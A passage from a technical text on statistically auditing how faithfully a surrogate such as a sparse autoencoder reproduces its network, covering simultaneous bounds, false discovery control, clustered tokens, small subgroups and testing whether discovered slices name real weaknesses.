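2. Draw a new audit set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and recalculate every group's rate.
3. Subtract each group's new rate from its original rate, multiply the difference by the square root of the group's share of the audit set, and divide by the standard deviation of disagreement over the whole set. Record only the largest result across all groups.
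4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times and call the 95th percentile of the recorded values t.

The upper limit for each group is then

observed disagreement rate + t × standard deviation/√(group's share).

Small groups vary more by chance, so multiplying by the square root in step 3 puts large and small groups on the same scale. Using the largest result from each repetition makes the limits hold jointly, meaning that with about 95% probability, no group's true rate exceeds its limit. The highest limit is therefore also a limit for the worst group, whichever it is.

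Limits that hold for all groups at once are wider. With 20 groups of 50 and an observed disagreement rate of 5%, the upper limit is about 10% for a single group and about 14% when it must hold for all 20 simultaneously.

Very small groups get much wider limits. Below a threshold, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data, halving a group's share quadruples its margin. They accept this because rates in tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise determine t and widen the limits for all the other groups.

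The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, limits meant to hold 90% of the time held in 84% of trials with 100 observations and in 88% with 1,600. The theory also assumes that the score has a maximum, unless the list of groups is finite. KL divergence has no maximum, so an auditor who measures it on every possible range of document lengths would have to cap it.

Flagging uses a weaker standard, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. For each group, they bootstrap the standard error of its score and calculate a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the group were exactly at the permitted limit. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the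 kth p-value is at most k × α/m, and flags the first k groups.

Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, and the auditor accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the auditor flags the first three groups. With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor would compare every p-value with 0.02 and flag only the first two.

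Cherian and Candès applied this method to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The data covered 6,781 people in 58 subgroups formed from race, sex and age, although the paper gives the number as 48 elsewhere. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every subgroup under 25.

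They also looked for groups in which a high-risk label was at least 5 points less reliable than average. The method flagged only three groups: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so all three flags may come from one problem among young white women. A false discovery rate counts them as three discoveries, and a reader who counts flags could overstate how widespread the problem is.

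The proof for overlapping groups requires a yes-or-no score and a reference value that the auditor knows in advance. An audit of a classifier's surrogate can meet both conditions by counting disagreements and comparing each group's disagreement rate with a fixed threshold, such as 3%. If the audit uses KL divergence instead, the method is proven to work only when the groups do not overlap, though Cherian and Candès expect it to work more widely. On census data that did not meet the conditions, false flags stayed well below the 10% limit.

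### Choosing a tolerance

With enough data, an auditor can detect a difference between almost any two groups, even one too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. Like Cherian and Candès, they separate two tasks, but both of their tasks involve finding bad groups. A certification test supports a formal finding that a group exceeds the tolerance, and limits false accusations. A screening test gives an early warning, and accepts more false alarms so that it misses fewer bad groups.

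In their main simulation of many groups, they divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 each. Every observation had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. They combined each test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

| True excess over the tolerance | Certification | Screening | More sensitive screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 18% | 46% |
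| 0.35 | 62% | 61% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 89% | 95% |

*The first row gives the share of audits that wrongly flagged at least one group when all 26 were exactly at the tolerance. The other rows give the share of groups flagged when all 26 exceeded it. Observations followed a normal distribution.*

At a fidelity of 95%, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no agreement score is about 22 points, so an excess of 0.20 standard deviations is about 4 points of fidelity. With 38 inputs per group, the certification test would miss most gaps of that size. The more sensitive screening test would find nearly half of them, but it would raise a false alarm in nine out of ten audits if every group were exactly at the limit. Tang and colleagues warn against treating a screening alert as a formal finding.

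Tang and colleagues' reanalysis of COMPAS is less convincing than their simulations. They certify that a high-risk label is followed by reoffending at least 2.51 percentage points more often for African-American defendants than for white ones, and call this a stronger result than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès certified. But the two analyses used different numbers of people (2,174 and 2,525). Their theory also requires the reference rate to be much more precise than the group's rate, but they estimated it from the white defendants in the same data. Ignoring the error in that estimate raises the lower limit. Cherian and Candès accounted for this error by recalculating the reference rate in every bootstrap sample.

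Tang and colleagues also calculated separate limits for many combinations of race, sex and age without correcting for the number of combinations. The worst result, a deficit of at least 15.42 points for white women under 25, is therefore less certain than its 90% confidence level suggests. Cherian and Candès corrected for multiple groups and flagged the same group, so the deficit itself is probably real.

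### Confirming a slice on new inputs

A search for slices compares far more subsets than a list of named groups contains. If an algorithm examines 1,000 independent slices of 50 inputs, and true fidelity is 95% in all of them, the worst slice's measured fidelity will average 83%. On new inputs, the same slice would average 95%.

An auditor could try to correct for every slice the search might have returned. The simultaneous bounds of Cherian and Candès can cover even infinite collections of slices, such as all ranges of age and income. However, the bounds loosen as the collection grows, and methods that cluster embeddings have no fixed collection to correct for.

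Splitting the audit set avoids both problems. Cherian and Candès recommend it for flagging when there are too many possible subgroups to list. The auditor fits a regression tree to one half of the data, treats each leaf as a subgroup, and tests those subgroups on the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the subgroups, the auditor has to correct only for the ones tested on it. If a search over 59,048 combinations of attributes produces five candidates, the auditor corrects for five tests.

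Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for each stage, so the first test may fail to confirm a real slice. Suppose a search of the first half finds a slice where the surrogate and the network disagree on 12 of 60 inputs (80% fidelity), and in the second half they disagree on 6 of 60 (90%). If the slice's true fidelity were 95%, six or more disagreements would still occur 8% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. The auditor should then find or write more inputs that match the slice's description and run both models on them.

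The second half stops being independent once the auditor uses it to improve a slice. Someone who sees that "recipes" is inconclusive and changes the description to "recipes with metric units" needs fresh data to test the new description. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because copies of a passage with an unusual disagreement can appear in both halves and make the disagreement look replicated.

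Splitting the data can also help with named groups. If the auditor picks the worst group on one half and measures its fidelity on the other, the second score isn't lowered by the chance variation that helped put that group last. In the opening example, the second score would average 95% instead of 89%. It may still be higher than the true worst-group fidelity, because the auditor can pick the wrong group on the first half.

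### Tokens from the same document

All the sample sizes above assume independent inputs. Tokens from one document are not independent, since a surrogate that misreads the document's subject or style may go wrong throughout. A standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language model tests, is the design effect:

1 + correlation × (tokens per document − 1).

The correlation measures how much more alike two tokens' scores are when the tokens come from the same document. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

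With 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 499 = 10.98. The 500,000 tokens are therefore equivalent to about 45,500 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times what the usual formula gives. Doubling the length of the documents to 1,000 tokens raises the effective number of tokens to only about 47,700, while doubling the number of documents raises it to about 91,000.

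*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much the standard error grows when the correlation between related questions is taken into account. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for correlation between questions about the same passage made its standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. The standard error became 1.88 times as large for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times as large for another reading test. These figures are for accuracy, and disagreements between a surrogate and its network may be more or less correlated.

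An auditor doesn't need to know the correlation to use Miller's method. For each document, the auditor adds up the differences between its tokens' scores and the overall average. The auditor then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tokens. If scores within documents are unrelated, the positive and negative differences largely cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error. If a document's tokens all score badly, the differences add up to a large total, which increases the standard error.

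The method needs enough documents in each group. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%. A group of 12 long contracts could be too small even if it contains 200,000 tokens.

For the bootstrap, the auditor should likewise resample whole documents, and when splitting the audit set, keep each document in one half. The same problem arises when a model gives several answers to each prompt. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test comparing all pairs of answers can find calibration errors in a perfectly calibrated model, because answers to the same prompt often share their mistakes. The paper's own test averages the answers to each prompt first and compares only different prompts.

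### An audit with 20-person groups

A worst-group comparison may reveal little when groups are small, as a recent distillation audit illustrates. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) trained a network with 8,546 parameters to imitate one with 53 million. On 2,000 people from the Adult data, the small network was almost as accurate as the large one (84.5% against 85.0%). But its equalized-odds gap between racial groups was larger, at 0.490 against 0.431. This gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. Dey and Kumar conclude that average accuracy can hide growing disparities.

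The general point is correct, but this result is weak evidence for it. They trained the small network only once, so another random seed might have produced a smaller gap than the original network's. They also give no interval for their measure, which is a difference between extremes. Lum and colleagues showed that such measures are biased upwards.

The groups are also very small. Dey and Kumar included the four racial groups with at least 20 people in the test set. About 24% of people in the data have high incomes, so a group of 20 would have about five high earners. Changing the prediction for one of them would move the group's true positive rate by about 20 percentage points, more than three times the reported increase in the gap.

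Their one example is not much larger. The true positive rate for Black applicants rose from 0.474 to 0.632, which matches 9 and 12 correct predictions among 19 people. If those are the counts, the net gain is three correct predictions. Even if no prediction changed in the other direction, all three changes would favor the same network a quarter of the time by chance.

The overall true positive rate also casts doubt on the comparison. Dey and Kumar write that the rate rose in every racial group they examined, but elsewhere they report that it fell from 0.612 to 0.595 for all 2,000 people. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, so both statements could hold for the same network only if the excluded group, with fewer than 20 people, accounted for the whole decline. The decline corresponds to about eight fewer true positives, and the excluded group would have had to lose more than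 that to offset the gains elsewhere. The two results more likely come from different training runs, in which case the difference between runs may be as large as the effect.

An audit of fidelity on the same 2,000 people would have more data, because fidelity uses every member of a group, while a true positive rate uses only the high earners. Agreement is also a paired comparison, made person by person. Miller recommends paired comparisons for two models tested on the same questions because they remove the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

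### The cost of dropping or pooling small groups

Dey and Kumar left out the smallest racial group to avoid misleading statistics, and Tang and colleagues left six combinations of race and age out of their analysis of women because each had fewer than eight people. Such cutoffs remove the noisiest scores, but the remaining groups can still be very uncertain:

| Inputs in the group, none with a disagreement | Highest plausible disagreement rate |
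|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

*Upper limits at 95% confidence for a single group.*

Dropping a group also means that nobody learns whether the surrogate works for it. "Worst-group fidelity" then covers only the groups large enough to include, which a reader may not notice. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

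The usual alternative is to merge small groups into a category such as "other". *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that the merged groups may have little in common. If three groups of equal size have fidelities of 99%, 99% and 70%, the merged category scores 89%, which is too low for two of the groups and far too high for the third.

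A compromise is to move each group's score part of the way towards the overall average. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes. A group's own mean is correct on average but unreliable in small groups, and the overall mean is stable but wrong for any group that differs from it. A standard formula between them gives the group's own score a weight of

variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's score).

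The corrected variance of Lum and colleagues can supply the between-group variance. Suppose overall fidelity is 95%, true fidelity varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a group of 20 has an observed score of 80%. The standard error of that score is about 4.9 points, so its weight is 9/(9 + 24) ≈ 0.27 and the adjusted score is about 91%.

Adjusted scores are closer to the truth on average, but they are least reliable for the group an auditor is looking for. If the surrogate's true fidelity on that group is 80%, the adjustment hides more than two thirds of the shortfall. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* proposes a regression that estimates each small group's score from related groups. This can give usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, but the estimates also depend on which patterns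 the regression includes. In the earlier example, a surrogate had 80% fidelity for older women and younger men and 100% for everyone else. A regression with only separate terms for age and sex would estimate 90% for all four groups.

For text, it is usually better to collect more inputs from the small group. When the group has no more members, the auditor can publish the raw counts and the upper limit they imply, such as "No disagreements among 12 people, so the rate could be as high as 22%." This is more informative than leaving the group out of the table.

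## Whether a discovered slice names a real weakness

Suppose a search returns 20 texts on which a surrogate and its network disagree, and all 20 are recipes. An auditor will usually conclude that the surrogate does badly on recipes in general. That claim covers thousands of texts the search didn't return, so it can be false even though the surrogate did badly on all 20.

Automatic slice discovery occasionally returns a slice on which the model does not underperform. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that a vision model performed slightly better on one of Domino's top five slices than on the data as a whole. But going from a list of examples to a description causes more trouble, because people act on the description. If a slice is described as "recipes", a developer may retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on cookery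 websites, which wastes effort if recipes were not the problem.

### What people conclude from a slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled user studies to future work. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran one in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a classifier to recognize objects in everyday photographs and studied photographs in which it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's own activations to two dimensions and then clusters them. As a baseline, they drew four random samples of these photographs.

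Fifteen students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they saw 20 photographs with the classifier's errors marked, described one kind of photograph on which the classifier seemed to do badly, and selected the photographs that fit the description. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each set.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how similar they were to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. A description counted as correct if the classifier recognized the object at least 20 percentage points less often in these photographs than in the 100 that CLIP ranked as most typical of the object. The researchers found at least 15 fitting photographs for each of 136 descriptions, and 51% of those descriptions were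 correct.

| Source of the set | Correct | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, with a different ranking | Photographs that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |

*The different ranking favors photographs that match the description better than they match the object's name. It also uses all photographs of the object for comparison.*

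Domino's advantage over random errors was the only statistically significant difference between methods in the main check. But random errors also led to a correct description a third of the time, so some of the success probably reflects what people already know about difficult photographs. Few people have similar intuitions about which texts an SAE reconstructs badly, so these success rates may not carry over to surrogates.

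Slices whose photographs obviously belonged together were no more trustworthy than muddled ones. Overall, 61% of the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices were correct, compared with 60% of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs. The three readers also often disagreed, giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices and three different ones for 30%.

The middle columns of the table show how much the verdict depends on the photographs used to check it. CLIP probably favors clear, typical views. The classifier recognized broccoli in 88% of the photographs CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues also took the photographs for this check from the test set the algorithms had searched. Those photographs may have included some of a slice's own errors, which would make its description look more accurate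 than it was.

### When a slice contains only the failures

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If an algorithm returned only the misclassified 10%, the classifier would appear to be wrong about all such photographs.

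The same can happen with a surrogate that agrees with its network on 90% of all texts, including 90% of 400 recipes. A search could return only the 40 recipes on which the two disagree. The description "recipes" fits every member of this slice, and fidelity within it is 0%, yet the surrogate is as faithful on recipes as on texts overall. The completeness objection is that the slice does not contain everything its description covers.

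Slice discovery algorithms search for similar inputs with high error, which favors slices that omit the surrogate's successes. For example, leaving out the recipes on which the surrogate agrees with the network raises a slice's error without making the remaining recipes less alike. Testing on held-out texts doesn't help if the auditor assigns them to the slice partly by whether the surrogate and network disagree, because the slice would again collect failures and its low fidelity would appear to replicate. The auditor has to decide which new texts belong without looking at the disagreements.

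Tests with planted failures can hide the problem. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial images of shapes and deliberately mislabeled some kinds of image, so accuracy was near zero on those kinds and 99% on the rest. Only 2–9% of the slices returned by four algorithms lay outside the planted failures. But with so few errors elsewhere, a slice made up entirely of errors was almost certain to lie inside a real weakness. Natural errors are more scattered, as they were in the study with students.

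### Collecting everything that fits a description

The remedy is to start from the description and find all the inputs that match it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, call this semantic slicing and cite the human study as a reason for it. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question. In its most accurate automatic version, a large language model answers the question for eight texts, and a smaller model then answers it for every text in the dataset, using those eight as examples. The texts answered "yes" form the slice.

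A keyword search would miss many of the examples that fit a slice's description. For instance, a comment about Muslims may mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of those that discussed a hotel's location. SemSlicer labeled 6,000 online comments for one description in about 13.5 minutes, at a cost of $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

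Yang and colleagues then compared a classifier's accuracy on each slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset, using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Of 26 slices with known members, seven had significantly lower accuracy. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

It did so even though its slices were imperfect, with an average F1 score of 71.6%. Wrongly included texts usually make a real weakness look smaller than it is. If a surrogate disagrees with its network on 20% of true recipes and 3% of other texts, and 60% of the texts labeled as recipes really are recipes, the measured rate will be about 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 3% = 13.2%, which is below 20% but still well above 3%.

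Mistakes in labeling which examples belong to a slice can also create an accuracy gap. In a hate speech dataset, SemSlicer wrongly flagged comments about gay people as a weakness. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.4%, but only 63.8% on the comments SemSlicer selected. This may be because SemSlicer included comments about trans people, on which accuracy was 53.3%. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the included and excluded texts before accepting the result.

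A description can also be accurate but miss what the user meant. One researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. After reading them, the researcher realized that the interesting texts involved a power imbalance between people, and SemSlicer produced new slices for that description.

*GH-ESD* replaces the yes-or-no label with a score between 0 and 1 for how well a description fits a region of an image. If the description names a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. By default, the method fits slopes of error against score in many overlapping windows and keeps a description if the steepest slope is above 0.2. Like the worst of many group scores, the steepest of many slopes can be large by chance. A stricter version requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score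 and error.

### Failures that the embedding does not separate

Semantic slicing can only test a description that somebody has proposed. For a search to propose one, the embedding must separate the failing inputs from the others. Suppose a surrogate fails on sarcastic reviews, and an embedding gives sarcastic and sincere reviews of the same restaurant nearly identical numbers. No cluster based on those numbers can contain the sarcastic reviews without the sincere ones. An algorithm that also uses the surrogate's disagreements with the network could still pull out the failures, but it would group them by their errors, and a person would have to notice the sarcasm.

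Plumb and colleagues measured how much the representation matters. A planted failure counted as found if slices lying mostly within it covered most of its images:

| Method | Representation | Found, artificial images | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own, in two dimensions | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | Another classifier's | 43% | 9% |

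*"Most" meant at least 80% for artificial images and 50% for photographs.*

On the artificial images, all four methods were less likely to find failures that depended on whether a square was above or below the middle of the picture. The performance of PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which used the classifier's own representation, depended less on the kind of property that defined a failure. On photographs, Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because its CLIP embedding suits photographs better than artificial shapes. The best embedding for one audit may work poorly for another.

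Every method also found fewer failures when a classifier had several. Many misses occurred because an algorithm merged two failures into one slice. Someone describing such a slice could easily choose a phrase that fit neither failure.

### Searching with the surrogate's own features

The choice of embedding is especially delicate when the surrogate is an SAE, because the SAE's own features look like a convenient option. Each feature has a readable description, so a slice could be all the texts on which one or a few features are active. Defining slices this way would arguably hide some of the SAE's own failures, though no published experiment appears to have tested this.

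If an SAE has no feature for drug doses, a clinical note that mentions a dose will activate features for its other contents, such as numbers, dates or lists. Information about the dose ends up in the reconstruction error, which a search among the features does not use. The search may place some of these notes near shopping lists and others near sports results, so they do not form a slice.

Even when a concept has a feature, that feature may not be active on every instance of the concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial data in which a specific property occurs only alongside a more general one. The SAE learned a feature for the general property that switched off whenever the specific property was present, because training rewards having fewer active features. In a language model, according to Karvonen and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S might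 be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. A slice based on that feature would leave out any surrogate failures on the missing 5%.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how often SAE features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. They sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE and tested the 2,061 that met their criteria. For each feature, a language model wrote ten new texts resembling those that activate it, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a sample of the new texts that failed to activate a feature, human judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples.

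Most interpretable features did well on the test, but it left out 79% of the sampled features, many because they were too rare to supply enough examples. The rare ones may matter most for unusual text. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so adding features may not close the gaps.

The argument may be wrong, because clinical notes might still activate enough general medical features to form a cluster even if the SAE has no feature for doses. In their work on active slice discovery, Zhang and colleagues recognized one slice of a toxicity dataset almost as well from SAE features as from activations. But people had defined that slice in advance, and nothing suggests that the SAE represented it badly.

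*CB-SLICE* has a similar limit. It builds slices from the concepts that a classifier was trained to predict, and it leaves incomplete and noisy concept sets to future work.

Training two SAEs on the same layer, one with clinical text in its training data and one without, could settle the matter. Clinical text is promising because *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose SAEs left more learnable structure unexplained there than SAEs trained on the subject. The first step would be to confirm that the SAE trained without clinical text changes the network's predictions more on clinical notes, as measured by KL divergence. The same search would then run on a mixture of clinical and ordinary text, using the SAE's features, its reconstructions and the original activations in turn. The reconstructions have as many dimensions as the activations, so a difference between the results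 for those two could not come from the number of dimensions.

If the argument is right, removing clinical text from training should make the notes harder to find with the features and reconstructions than with the original activations. If all three searches found the notes equally well, the argument would be wrong, at least for that subject. Repeating the test with other subjects and random seeds would show whether the result generalizes.

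### A slice as a hypothesis

Defenders of slice discovery can accept most of these objections and still find it useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that an unreliable feature does little harm if it is used only to suggest an idea. Once someone has put the idea into words, people or a language model can label the data directly, without the feature, which would expose a wrong description.

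Features need this check too, because their descriptions can be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether single neurons respond to all the texts that fit GPT-4's descriptions of them, and only to those texts. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

Testing a description on fresh inputs can show that it is wrong, but it can't reveal a weakness that the search missed. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which is another reason to search with more than one embedding.

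Disagreement between readers about what a slice contains can help, because each description is a hypothesis to test. Suppose an auditor inserts an SAE into a language model and compares the most likely next word with and without it on 10,000 prompts. The two versions disagree on 10% of them. A search of half the prompts returns a slice of 20, and the versions disagree on all of them. One reader describes the slice as "about medicine", which fits 16 of the 20 prompts. Another writes "contains an abbreviated unit, such as mg or km", which fits 14.

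A separate language model now labels the other 5,000 prompts for both descriptions, without access to the disagreements:

| | Abbreviated unit | No abbreviated unit |
|---|---|---|
| About medicine | 12 of 40 (30%) | 13 of 160 (8%) |
| Other subjects | 48 of 160 (30%) | 427 of 4,640 (9%) |

*Prompts on which the two versions disagree.*

The versions disagree on 25 of the 200 medical prompts, or 12.5%. At the overall rate of 10%, chance would produce 25 or more disagreements about one time in seven, so medicine is not a confirmed weakness, although the true rate could be as high as 18%. The versions disagree on 60 of the 200 prompts with abbreviated units, far more than chance would explain even after a correction for testing two descriptions. Abbreviated units are therefore a real weakness, even though that description fit fewer members of the slice than the medical one did.

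The abbreviation might still only be correlated with the real cause, such as technical writing. To test this, the auditor writes 100 new pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the unit is abbreviated, as in "5 mg" and "5 milligrams". If the surrogate and the network disagree on 31 prompts with the abbreviation and 10 with the full word, the abbreviation itself makes the surrogate less faithful.

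The auditor can report that the surrogate disagrees with the network on about 30% of prompts with abbreviated units (95% confidence interval 24–37%), compared with 10% overall.
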